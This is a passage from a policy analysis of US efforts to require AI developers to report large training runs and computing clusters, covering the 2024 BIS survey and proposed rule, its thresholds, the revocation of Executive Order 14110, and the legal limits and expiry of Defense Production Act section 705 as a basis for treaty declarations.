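BIS does not seem to have published how many companies received the survey, how many answered, whether any refused, or what it learned. Under the proposed rule, companies that had already submitted complete information in the survey would not have to submit it again, so at least one company had probably replied. But the same notice estimates that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, a strangely wide range for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. Perhaps BIS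 wanted to avoid revealing anything about individual companies, or perhaps the survey had left it unsure of the number.

Confidentiality law is a good reason to keep the individual replies secret, but a weaker reason to withhold a count of them, which would have shown whether the main companies complied. Without that count, the survey is evidence that BIS was willing to demand information about AI, but offers little evidence of how well the demand worked.

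### Who would have had to report under the proposed rule

BIS announced the proposed rule on 9 September 2024, published it two days later and took comments until 11 October. The rule would have added a section to the regulations on industrial base surveys and, in effect, created a survey that continued indefinitely.

The reporting duty applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, any individual in the United States, and any organisation formed under American law, including its foreign branches. Organisations included universities and non-profits as well as companies.

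This definition does not quite match US territory, which a treaty declaration would normally cover. An American company's foreign branch would have had to report a cluster in Norway. A foreign company that owned a cluster in Virginia directly, without an American subsidiary, might not have had to, because the part of the definition that depends on location applies only to individuals. Foreign companies usually set up American subsidiaries for large investments, so the gap might have been small. For a treaty, though, BIS would have needed to rewrite the definition, or at least separate domestic clusters from foreign ones before passing the list on.

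A covered person had to report if it carried out, or planned to carry out within six months, an "applicable activity". The two applicable activities were conducting a training run above the threshold and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above the threshold. When one company rented a large cluster from another to train a model, the owner would report the cluster and the developer would report the run. A verifier could compare the two reports, and would have good reason to ask questions about a run that could not be matched to a known cluster.

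### From the quarterly notice to the answers

Notices were due by email on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each had to cover the quarter that had just ended and plans for the next six months, so the April notice would include anything planned up to 15 October.

The notice only had to identify the activities. BIS would then send the company detailed questions, which it would have 30 calendar days to answer. If a notice or an answer was incomplete, BIS would notify the company, which would have 14 days to correct it and another 14 days each time a correction was still incomplete. If the answers were complete but unclear, BIS could ask the company to clarify them within seven days. The company could request an extension only at this stage.

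The proposed rule listed the minimum subjects that the questions had to cover, closely following the part of section 4.2 on models. The list included training plans and security, the ownership and protection of weights, red-team results, and other information on safety, reliability or risks to national security. It did not mention the location or total computing power of a cluster, although the order specifically demanded both. BIS could still have asked about them because the list was not exhaustive, but it is odd that the rule left the questions most like those in a treaty to the agency's discretion.

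After a company notified BIS of an activity, it had to send an affirmation in each of the next seven quarters if it had nothing new to report. The affirmations would help BIS distinguish a company that had stopped large-scale training from one that had forgotten to file. After seven affirmations in a row, the company could stop filing until it had another activity to report.

BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents and gave no dollar figure. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time. That is very little for a company that can afford a cluster of this size, but the estimate may be too low because companies would probably have lawyers and security staff check every answer. BIS planned to collect the reports under a Paperwork Reduction Act approval it already held for its industrial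 surveys, so it would not have needed a separate approval for the AI questions.

### How the thresholds changed

The proposed rule kept the order's main numbers but changed several of the conditions around them.

| | Interim thresholds in the order | Thresholds in the proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations to train the model | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
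| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | None; BIS planned a separate survey |
| Peak speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
| Network speed within a cluster | More than 100 Gbit/s | More than 300 Gbit/s |
| Location of the machines | Together in a single data centre | No such condition |

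BIS did not explain why it tripled the network speed threshold. Training a large model involves constant traffic between chips, so a fast network suggests that the owner means to use the machines together. The higher threshold would exclude more of the clusters that companies built for other work. It would also exclude a cluster with links of 200 Gbit/s, a common speed in the previous generation of AI data centres, even if it had enough chips to train a very large model. An owner who wanted to avoid reporting could choose slower links and accept some loss of efficiency.

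By contrast, dropping the requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre widened the reporting rules. Under the order, a company could have split a cluster between two neighbouring buildings and argued that neither half reached the threshold. The proposed rule would have counted the two halves together if fast data centre networking connected them. Developers have become more interested in training across several sites, so this change would be more useful now.

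"Sparsity" is a feature of some chips that skips calculations involving zeros. Manufacturers often advertise the speed with this feature on, which can be twice the ordinary speed. The rule used the ordinary speed. It also counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations, in line with industry practice. Without details like these, two owners of identical clusters could report numbers that differed by a factor of two or four.

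The most important difference in wording may be that the order counted the computing power used to train a model, while the rule counted the power used in a training run. Developers now often train a model in stages, starting with pre-training and then using reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The rule defined training broadly enough to include both stages. But it did not specify whether a company had to add them together, so a developer with two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations each might have argued that it had no run to report.

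### One reporting cycle

Suppose BIS had issued the rule unchanged and it applied from the start of 2025. An American company buys a cluster with a peak speed just above 10^20 operations per second. (A cluster of exactly 10^20 would meet the order's threshold but not the rule's.) The cluster arrives on 1 September, and on 1 November the company starts training a model on it.

No cluster runs at its peak speed for long, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 per cent of its peak, this cluster carries out 4 × 10^19 operations per second. At that rate, the run crosses the model threshold of 10^26 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, at the end of November. Had the run used biological data, it would have crossed the order's lower threshold of 10^23 within 42 minutes.

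The company first writes to BIS on 15 April, less than six months before it buys the cluster. BIS sends its questions on 1 May, and the answers are due on 31 May. On 10 June, BIS tells the company that some answers are incomplete, and the company has until 24 June to correct them. On 1 July, BIS asks for a clarification by 8 July, almost three months after the company first wrote and before it owns the cluster.

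The next notice is due a week later. It covers plans up to 15 January, so it must mention the planned training run as well as the cluster, and BIS sends questions about the run. The October notice reports that the cluster has arrived and that the run has not yet taken place. The notice of 15 January 2026 reports that the run took place.

BIS would therefore know about the run more than three months before it started, but it might have to wait much longer for the safety results. If the company finishes its red-team tests in December, it may not have to report them until it answers the questions that follow the January notice, in mid-February or later. The rule would not stop the company from releasing the model in the meantime. CAISI's pre-release tests are better suited to providing safety results before a model is released. A quarterly schedule works reasonably well for declarations of where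 and when a company trains, which are less urgent.

If the company then has no more large runs or purchases, it sends seven affirmations, the last on 15 October 2027. After that, it has nothing more to report to BIS, even if the cluster is still running, because the rule applies to coming into possession of a cluster, not continuing to own one. BIS's explanation of the rule is broader, referring to organisations that "possess" clusters, so BIS might have fixed the wording in the final version. A treaty would need that fix, because the other parties would want a current list of every large cluster, not a record of recent purchases.

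### The thresholds in 2025 and 2026

In September 2024, relying on an April 2024 count by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, BIS wrote that the order's threshold was higher than the computing power used to train all or virtually all models in use. The rule was therefore mostly about future models at that point.

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Epoch later estimated that its training took between four and five times 10^26 operations. Leading developers mostly keep such figures private, which is an argument for compulsory reporting. Outsiders can make only rough estimates, often based on the number of chips and the length of the training run.

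Clusters reached the threshold at about the same time. In 2024, xAI opened its Colossus cluster in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can carry out about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common format for training, so the cluster's peak was about 9.9 × 10^19, just below the threshold. At 8-bit precision, which some developers also use in training, the chips are twice as fast, which puts the cluster well above the threshold. The proposed rule did not specify a precision, and BIS would have had to settle this before anyone could check a declaration. Within months, xAI doubled the cluster, which put it above the threshold at either precision.

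Newer chips lowered the number of machines needed to reach a peak of 10^20 operations per second. About 45,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which became widely available in 2025, can do so at 16-bit precision. The largest sites that companies planned for 2026 use around a gigawatt of power, enough for several hundred thousand chips of that generation and a peak near 10^21 operations per second. At 40 per cent of its peak, a site like that could perform 10^26 operations in less than three days.

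In its notice, BIS acknowledged that more companies would cross the thresholds over the next few years and suggested that the Secretary could limit their number by raising the thresholds. That would keep the paperwork manageable. But developers get more out of each operation as their methods improve, so a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2026 should be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2024. If BIS raised the threshold tenfold to keep the number of reports steady, it would stop receiving reports on models more capable than those it originally wanted to know about.

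The order sensibly let the Commerce Department change the thresholds without a new order. A treaty might need a similar arrangement. If the parties had to renegotiate the treaty to change its thresholds, the numbers could be out of date before the first declarations arrived.

### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, in Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. The revocation ended the instruction for Commerce to require reports from AI companies, along with the interim thresholds. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, Trump told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his own AI policy.

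The revocation left in place the DPA and Executive Order 13603, through which President Obama had delegated the relevant power to Commerce in 2012. BIS also kept its regulations on industrial base surveys and could still use them to study other industries. If section 705 of the DPA allows BIS to demand reports from AI developers, an administration that wanted another survey could have BIS send one without Biden's order.

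The effect on the January 2024 survey is less clear. BIS had issued it under the DPA, so the end of the executive order did not automatically cancel a company's duty to answer. But a company that still owed an answer faced little risk of enforcement, and there is no public sign that BIS pursued anyone. The information BIS had already received remained protected because the confidentiality rules come from the statute.

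The President ended the policy of compulsory AI reporting with one signature, but the powers it relied on remain, so another President could restart it just as quickly.

### Did BIS withdraw the proposed rule?

BIS does not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposed rule. Eight months after the revocation, the agency's list of planned regulations still included the rule at the "final rule stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025).

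The Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* explains that agencies use that label for final rules and other final actions they expect to take within 12 months. A rule withdrawn since the previous edition should appear under "completed" actions instead. The entry is therefore decent evidence that BIS had not withdrawn the proposal by then, but weak evidence that BIS meant to finish it. Agencies sometimes carry old entries from one edition to the next, and the new administration had shown no interest in requiring these reports.

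Two later events could easily be mistaken for a withdrawal of the reporting rule. In March 2026, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft AI regulation from White House review, but that draft concerned exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). In July 2026, BIS published new regulatory plans. MLex's *US Commerce hints at copper inclusions process, AI export control plan* (2026) mentions a plan for export controls on AI technology but not the reporting rule, though the summary is short and could easily have omitted it.

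A proposed rule binds nobody, so its formal status makes no difference to companies. The proposal might save a future administration some time, because BIS already has the public comments and could in principle issue a final rule without starting again. But relying on comments from 2024 would be risky after the industry had changed so much, and a final rule has to be a logical outgrowth of the proposal. The 2024 text doesn't mention inspections or sharing reports with a treaty organisation, so if BIS wanted to add either, it would be safer to publish a new proposal.

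The Biden administration did not issue the final rule before Trump's inauguration, which came almost 15 months after Biden signed the order and just over three months after the comment period ended. A government that joined a treaty with a deadline for its first declaration would have to work faster or have its regulation ready in advance.

### BIS's case for regular reports

BIS had to justify the rule as a matter of national defense, because that is the purpose of the DPA. It began with AI companies' customers, writing that manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers use AI to make their equipment more manoeuvrable and accurate, satellite and radar companies use it to clean up signals, and security companies use it to detect cyberattacks faster. BIS argued that more powerful models could improve all these products, so the government needed to know how many American companies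 were developing such models or had the hardware to do so. The government could then decide whether the industry needed help.

That argument supports questions about training plans and clusters. BIS used other arguments to support the questions about safety. The armed forces can't use an unpredictable model in a weapon, so BIS wanted to see test results. Hostile states might disable or manipulate a model the military depended on, so BIS wanted to know how developers protected it. And if an enemy could use models to develop weapons, the government might need to invest in defences.

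BIS wanted reports every quarter because AI was changing too fast for a single survey, and officials needed up-to-date information for an "ongoing assessment" of the industry. Fixed dates would let companies plan the work, and a company with nothing new to report could send a short note. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, presented the rule as an extension of the agency's "long history" of surveying the defense industry. BIS has experience collecting sensitive commercial information, and CAISI would have to build up that experience almost from nothing if it took on the same job.

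Taken alone, the case for regular reports is persuasive. A computing cluster can go from plan to operation within a year, and a training run can begin and end between two annual surveys. If reports covered companies' plans for the next six months, the government would learn about most large runs before they started. The cost would be modest, and the companies would already have most of the information.

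The proposed rule makes a weaker case for declarations that other countries could trust, because the government would depend on what the companies chose to tell it. BIS could send back an incomplete answer, but the rule included no procedure for checking whether a complete answer was true. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed a partial remedy, a voluntary channel through which company staff and third parties could report directly to BIS. An engineer could use it to report an undeclared run, for example. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, was more concerned about speed and wanted companies to disclose unforeseen behaviour by their systems within a week of discovering it, instead of waiting until the next quarter. That would be useful for incidents but would add little to a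 list of clusters.

BIS also planned to keep the reports for its own use, and it promised to treat everything companies submitted as confidential under the DPA. Developers would have insisted on that promise, and it probably made honest answers more likely. But a treaty organisation would need at least some of the same information, and BIS had given companies no reason to expect that their submissions would be shared abroad.

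The strongest opposition came from people who thought BIS had chosen the wrong law. At a House hearing on the order, a member of Congress asked, "What does this have to do with defense production?" In June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte of California asked Raimondo much the same question. He said that Congress had intended the DPA to secure munitions in wartime, and that the AI developers in question had nothing to do with the defense supply chain.

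Raimondo replied that AI was "not tanks and missiles", but that modern defense depended on technology such as AI, semiconductors, data centres, satellites and drones. The exchange appears in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). The foundation, which generally opposes regulation of business, objected that the DPA exists to overcome shortages of critical goods and that the reporting demands would not increase the production of anything. By its account, Raimondo also suggested that Commerce was using the DPA because Congress had not provided newer tools, and she asked for more tools for BIS. The foundation answered that a lack of tools did not give Commerce the authority to require reports, which only Congress could grant.

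## Whether the Defense Production Act can support AI reporting

BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act for its January 2024 survey and its proposed reporting rule. Section 705 can very likely support a survey of AI companies, and perhaps regular reports for the government's own defense planning. It is a much weaker basis for declarations to a treaty organisation, and it expires if Congress does not renew it.

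### What section 705 lets the government demand

Section 705 lets the President, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports and records from "any person", inspect that person's premises and property, and take sworn testimony (U.S. Code, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*). The section does not list the industries it covers or set a minimum company size, so BIS could use it on cloud providers as well as AI developers. The 2024 proposal did not use the inspection power. BIS would need that power, and usually a warrant, to enter a data centre without the owner's consent.

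The main limit is that the President may demand only what is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" for enforcing or administering the DPA. That covered more in the 1950s, when the act also let the government control wages and prices. Until 1992, section 705 had a clause on information that the Office of Price Stabilization, the price control agency of the Korean War, had collected under it. Congress let the wage and price controls lapse after the war. The act's remaining parts mostly deal with priority for government contracts, financial help for suppliers, agreements with industry and reviews of foreign investment.

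In 2003, Congress amended the Defense Production Act to confirm that the President can collect information for "industry studies" of how well the US industrial base could support the national defense. BIS therefore doesn't have to tie its questions about AI to a particular contract or loan.

Before the government uses the power, an official with the authority to do so must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. If CAISI had obtained the same figures under a voluntary agreement, BIS would have to use them or explain why they were inadequate.

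A person who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The general federal law on criminal fines (18 U.S.C. § 3571) raises the maximum fine to $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for a company. These fines are too small to deter a company that spends billions of dollars on a cluster, though the risk of prison might deter its executives. The government can also ask a court to order compliance under section 706. This is probably a stronger deterrent, because a judge can keep increasing the fines on a company that defies the order. A company that lies in its report risks prosecution under the general law on false statements.

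### How the power reached BIS

The power reached BIS through Executive Order 13603, whose delegations to Commerce and other departments were still in place in June 2025, according to Levin (2025). Levin, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, gave this account in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, his testimony to a House subcommittee.

Other agency heads can also use the act's general powers when carrying out their own tasks under it. The Energy Department, for example, has the act's contract priority powers over energy, and could perhaps ask large data centres how much electricity they use. A President could move AI reporting from BIS to another department by changing the order, without asking Congress.

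The act allows fairly quick rulemaking. It requires only 30 days for public comments, the period BIS allowed in 2024, and in urgent cases an agency can issue a temporary rule without waiting for comments (50 U.S.C. § 4559). This speed would help a government with a treaty deadline.

### Section 705 is not the power to prioritise contracts

News stories about the Defense Production Act often concern Title I, which is a different power from the one at issue in AI reporting. Title I lets the President make a company accept a government contract and fill it before its other orders. Levin recounts that in April 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services used Title I for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors to make 30,000 ventilators.

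Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove safeguards that limited military uses of its models. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk instead, so the dispute did not settle whether Title I gives the government that power.

Even a broad reading of Title I would not let the government compel treaty declarations. Title I applies to materials, services and facilities, and its regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not normally supply. That would include reports on training runs, since no developer sells reports on its own. Still, the dispute makes it harder for the government to deny that AI is part of the defense industry, which helps the case for using section 705.

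### Are AI developers part of the defense industrial base?

The act defines "national defense" broadly. Besides military production, the definition covers energy, space, homeland security, the protection of critical infrastructure and activities directly related to them. Congress has widened it several times, including in 2009, when it added homeland security.

BIS has used the survey power before on companies with mostly civilian customers. In 2011, it asked telephone companies, including AT&T and Verizon, about foreign-made equipment and software in their networks. The armed forces use commercial networks, so a weakness in one could become a military problem. BIS made much the same argument about AI models in 2024.

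Representative Obernolte's objection that AI developers had nothing to do with the defense supply chain has been harder to defend since July 2025, when the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. BIS could reasonably study whether these companies have enough computing power to meet the military's needs, or whether a foreign government could steal their models.

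The Americans for Prosperity Foundation objected instead that reporting would not increase the production of anything. But the same objection would apply to a survey of shipyards, because no industry study directly increases production. Congress authorised these studies so that the government could find weaknesses before they caused a shortage.

Some questions in the 2024 proposal are harder to defend than others. The number of chips a company owns plainly affects what it could do for the armed forces, but whether its model can copy itself is further from the subject of an industrial study. BIS argued that the military can't depend on an unpredictable model. That is a good reason to ask about models the Pentagon uses or might buy, but it is less convincing for models that no part of the government wants.

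### Can a survey continue indefinitely?

The proposed rule would have turned a survey into a quarterly reporting duty with no end date. Opponents can argue that section 705 does not allow this, because it refers to "studies" and to an "investigation, inspection, or inquiry" with a defined scope and purpose. These words suggest a project that ends. In a more typical case, Newsroom America reported on 16 November 2026 that BIS and the Pentagon would survey about 500 manufacturing entities to learn what is holding back additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, in the defense industry. BIS can close that study once it has written up the answers, whereas quarterly reports from every company above a threshold look more like supervision.

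BIS has a good reply based on the statute's text. Section 705 lets the government require "reports" and recordkeeping by regulation, and a regulation normally applies until an agency changes it. Under the sentence added in 2003, the power "includes" industry studies, which suggests that studies are only one use of it.

Arms exporters must already report to BIS each year on large offset agreements, which are side deals that benefit the foreign buyer's economy. This shows that annual reporting to BIS is workable, but it does little to support the legal argument for AI reporting, because Congress created the duty in separate legislation in 1992. An opponent could argue that Congress passes specific legislation when it wants regular reports.

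BIS could lower the risk by announcing a two-year study, with quarterly updates and a published summary at the end, and then deciding whether it needed another. That would look much more like its usual work, but the other parties to a treaty would have to rely on BIS to keep finding reasons for new studies.

### Major questions and judicial deference

No court appears to have ruled on whether section 705 covers AI reporting. The 2024 survey led to no known lawsuit, and there was never a final rule to challenge. Any prediction has to rely on cases about other statutes.

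A company would probably invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on a little-used provision to shift electricity generation away from coal. In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the Court blocked a rule that required large employers to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested for it, reasoning that Congress had given the agency power over workplace safety, not public health in general. An AI company could similarly argue that Congress gave BIS power to study the defense industry, not to monitor AI safety.

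The Americans for Prosperity Foundation came close to making this argument in its reply to Raimondo. A company's lawyers would also cite her request for more tools for BIS, because asking Congress for new powers seems to admit that the existing ones are inadequate.

The government could reply that a reporting requirement is modest. AI may be enormously important to the economy, but the major questions doctrine concerns the importance of the power that the agency claims. The proposed rule would have required companies to file reports, but it would not have restricted which models they could train or release. The two rules in the Supreme Court cases would have changed how power companies generated electricity and what millions of workers had to do.

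The government could also argue that the major questions doctrine does not apply in national security cases, as Justice Kavanaugh wrote in a separate opinion in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). But that argument has looked weaker since *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), in which the Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the President impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine even though the case involved foreign affairs and a declared emergency. The other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. Kavanaugh, in dissent, repeated that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. A future government can't count on the words "national defense" to prevent a court from applying the doctrine.

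The end of judicial deference in *Loper Bright* is a limited problem for using section 705. The Court said Congress can still give an agency room for judgement, for example by using the word "appropriate". Section 705 contains that word and adds "in his discretion". Judges would decide for themselves where the power ends, but they should leave BIS some choice of questions within those limits.

A survey about clusters, chips and security would probably survive a court challenge, but a permanent rule that also covered every dangerous ability of every large model might not. BIS would be wise to write the rule so that a court could strike out the safety questions and leave the rest in force.

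### The compelled speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI raised a compelled-speech objection in December 2025, when it sued over a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A company could make a similar argument against a federal reporting requirement.

The objection is weakest when companies must report plain facts, such as the address and computing power of a cluster. The government already makes companies report income, accidents and pollution, and courts rarely see a constitutional problem. BIS also planned to keep the answers confidential, so a company would not have to tell its customers anything it disagreed with.

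Questions that call for an opinion are riskier. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the law made companies take a position on controversial subjects. BIS could run into the same problem if it asked developers whether their models were a danger to society. It could avoid much of this problem by asking which tests they had run and what the results were.

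Keeping answers confidential does not resolve every First Amendment objection. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made charities give California the names of their major donors, although the state had promised not to publish them. The foundation later criticised Commerce's use of the DPA. The case was about freedom of association, and reporting on a computing cluster does not raise a comparable privacy concern. But the decision suggests that BIS should be able to explain why it needs each answer.

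### Does a treaty declaration serve national defense?

The government can make a respectable argument that an international agreement to exchange declarations of large AI computing clusters would serve the national defense. The United States has often signed arms control treaties to reduce threats to itself. If foreign governments declared their largest clusters in return for American declarations, the Pentagon would learn things it could otherwise discover only through spying. The act's definition of national defense also includes homeland security, and an agreement that made a serious AI attack less likely would contribute to it.

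Section 705 lets the President collect information only to help him administer the DPA or study the industrial base, not whenever it would be good for national defense. A company that reports a cluster so that an international organization can check a treaty is helping to administer the treaty rather than the DPA. Congress seems to have recognized this difference before, since it passed separate statutes for declarations about chemical plants and civil nuclear sites even though section 705 already existed.

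BIS could try to solve this by collecting the data for its own study and letting the State Department reuse it. A court would then examine whether BIS's stated reason for the study was its real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's plan to add a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason, better enforcement of the Voting Rights Act, was contrived. A judge could reach the same conclusion about an industrial study if internal documents showed that BIS had designed it to collect data for a treaty.

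Under the same decision, officials can have more than one motive, so the treaty would not make the survey unlawful if defense planners needed the figures anyway. But BIS could ask only for what the study needed. A treaty might require a yearly statement that a known cluster had not changed, or details of idle machines, and defense planners might have no use for either.

### Could BIS pass the reports on?

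Section 705 has its own confidentiality clause, which covers information that the President considers confidential and any information that a company asks to keep confidential. Officials may not publish or disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to report.

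Companies would surely ask for confidentiality, so a treaty declaration would depend on the exception, which requires the President to find that withholding the information from the treaty organisation would harm the national defense. He could argue that other countries would stop sending their declarations if the United States withheld its own. Judges would probably be reluctant to contradict him, and the finding could also satisfy the Trade Secrets Act.

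But the next President could reverse the finding without consulting anyone, and a company that had trusted BIS with its secrets might answer the next survey as narrowly as it could.

Disclosure could also be expensive. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might have to pay compensation for taking private property if the Environmental Protection Agency disclosed trade secrets that Monsanto, a pesticide company, had submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after a new law specified how the agency might use them. BIS would therefore need to tell companies that it might share their reports with the treaty organisation before it collected them. It could not safely send abroad anything it had collected under a promise of confidentiality like the one in the 2024 proposal.

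BIS could instead combine the reports and send only national totals, as it does when it publishes survey results. Totals conceal individual companies' figures when a survey covers 500 manufacturers, but so few AI companies are above the thresholds that one could use its own figures to work out a good deal about the others. Totals would also be of little use to a verifier, which needs a list of individual clusters.

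Section 705 gives the power of on-site inspection to the President, who can delegate it to American officials. It has no provision for inspectors from an international organisation, who would probably need the company's consent to join them.

### How the act keeps expiring

PolicyRisk's *Termination of Chapter* (2026) reproduces the April 2026 version of the act's sunset clause. The clause exempts only four sections from expiry, and section 705 is not one of them. The exempt sections include those on voluntary agreements with industry and reviews of foreign investment.

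Congress has renewed parts of the act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). That is about once every 17 months. Some renewals lasted five or six years and others only days. In October 1990, Congress extended the act for 15 days and then let it lapse until the following August. It later backdated the renewal to cover the gap.

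The act lapsed again on 30 September 2025, and Congress has renewed it three times since.

| Measure | When it became law | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Stopgap funding law | November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| Annual defense authorisation act | December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Stopgap funding law (H.R. 6500) | September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The latest DPA extension was part of a bill that was originally about trade with Africa. The Senate replaced the bill's text with a funding law and a long list of extensions, and the House took up the new version on 1 September (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed it the next day (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). Section 2004 of the Senate text of 2 August changes the expiry date from September to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). *Surface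 transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (The Trucker, 2026) lists defense production among the authorities that the signed law extended.

If BIS had put the reporting rule into force in 2025, companies would have owed a notice on 15 October, two weeks after the act lapsed, and could have argued that they no longer had to file. They could make the same argument about the quarterly notice due on 15 January 2027 if Congress doesn't renew the act by 11 December.

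The defense authorisation act of December 2025 replaced the Defense Production Act's old expiry date with a new one, so the statute now reads as if it had never lapsed. But the Constitution bars Congress from making conduct a crime after the fact, so prosecutors could not safely charge a company for failing to file a report due during the lapse.

Companies might well file anyway, because they would expect Congress to renew the act and would want to stay on good terms with BIS. But their cooperation would again be voluntary whenever the act lapsed, and a treaty partner could not predict when that would happen.

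### Does section 705 last for two more years?

The President's powers under Section 705 seem to continue past the DPA's sunset date, because the section grants them while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". If that phrase means what it appears to mean, BIS could have kept demanding reports throughout the 2025 lapse, and could do so until December 2028 if the act expired for good this month.

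The best argument for this reading is that the phrase would otherwise have no effect. Courts try to give effect to every part of a statute, and Congress kept the phrase when it amended the section in 1992 and 2003. This reading also made sense in the 1950s, when investigators needed time after price controls ended to find out who had violated them.

The sunset clause weakens BIS's position because it ends section 705 itself, and a terminated section can hardly grant a power for another two years. Congress left section 705 off its list of sections to keep, and it rewrote the expiry clause in 2009, long after it wrote the two-year phrase. A court that had to choose between the phrase and the list could reasonably prefer the list, which is later and more specific.

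It is also unclear when the two years would begin. A few sections of the act never expire, so the government could argue that the act is always in effect and the two-year period never starts. That reading would make section 705's expiry date meaningless.

A court might take a middle course and let the government use the extra time only for matters that arose before the lapse. Under section 706, the end of a provision does not defeat a lawsuit or prosecution over something that happened before it ended, and a general statute on temporary laws has a similar rule (1 U.S.C. § 109). So BIS could probably pursue a company that had ignored a survey in August 2025, even during the October lapse. A new survey would be much harder to justify, because most of the programmes its information was meant to serve would also have ended.

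No court seems to have decided whether the two-year phrase can support quarterly declarations. An agency that relied on it to require them would risk the first lawsuit over the question.

### Proposals to amend the act

In April 2026, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), which would extend the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) found no companion bill in the Senate as of August. The House later included a renewal through 2031 in its version of the annual defense bill, which passed 216–212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*.

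That bill was still unfinished on 29 October, when The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) listed another stopgap law, lasting until January or March 2027, as one option Congress might take before the December deadline. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so a short extension would leave the longer one to the new Democratic majorities.

H.R. 7688 would change section 705 only modestly. It would raise the maximum fine for refusing to report from $10,000 to $100,000, an amount the general law on fines already allows. It would also bar the President from using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information. This should not affect a list of clusters, though BIS might have to reword questions about which employees can access a model's weights.

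Other parts of the bill relate to AI less directly. It would set up a subcommittee on emerging technology to study how fields such as AI, biotechnology and semiconductors affect the national defense. This would make it easier to argue that Congress considers AI a proper subject for the act, but the subcommittee's role would be to analyze. The bill would add public health emergencies to the definition of national defense, and a separate Senate bill (S. 3600) would add housing.

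Proposals like these can help either side in an argument about whether the act covers AI reporting. They show how far members of Congress are willing to stretch the words "national defense". They also suggest that members try to amend the act when they want it to cover a new subject, and neither of these two additions mentions AI reports.

The bill would not solve the treaty problems. Its changes to section 705 do not add a duty to report regularly or permission to share reports with an international organisation, and the section would still expire, in 2031. Congress could fix this by exempting section 705 from the sunset clause, adding treaty declarations to its purposes and rewriting the confidentiality clause. Those changes would amount to most of an implementing statute, so Congress might find it simpler to write a new one.

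## The case for using export control law

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and within hours the company switched both off for everyone. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. For collecting AI declarations, that act has two advantages over the Defense Production Act. It has no expiry date, and a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

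BIS enforces export control law every day and might also be able to use it to make AI companies report. In June, however, the government used only its power to stop exports, which is separate from the power to demand information.

### Eighteen days in June

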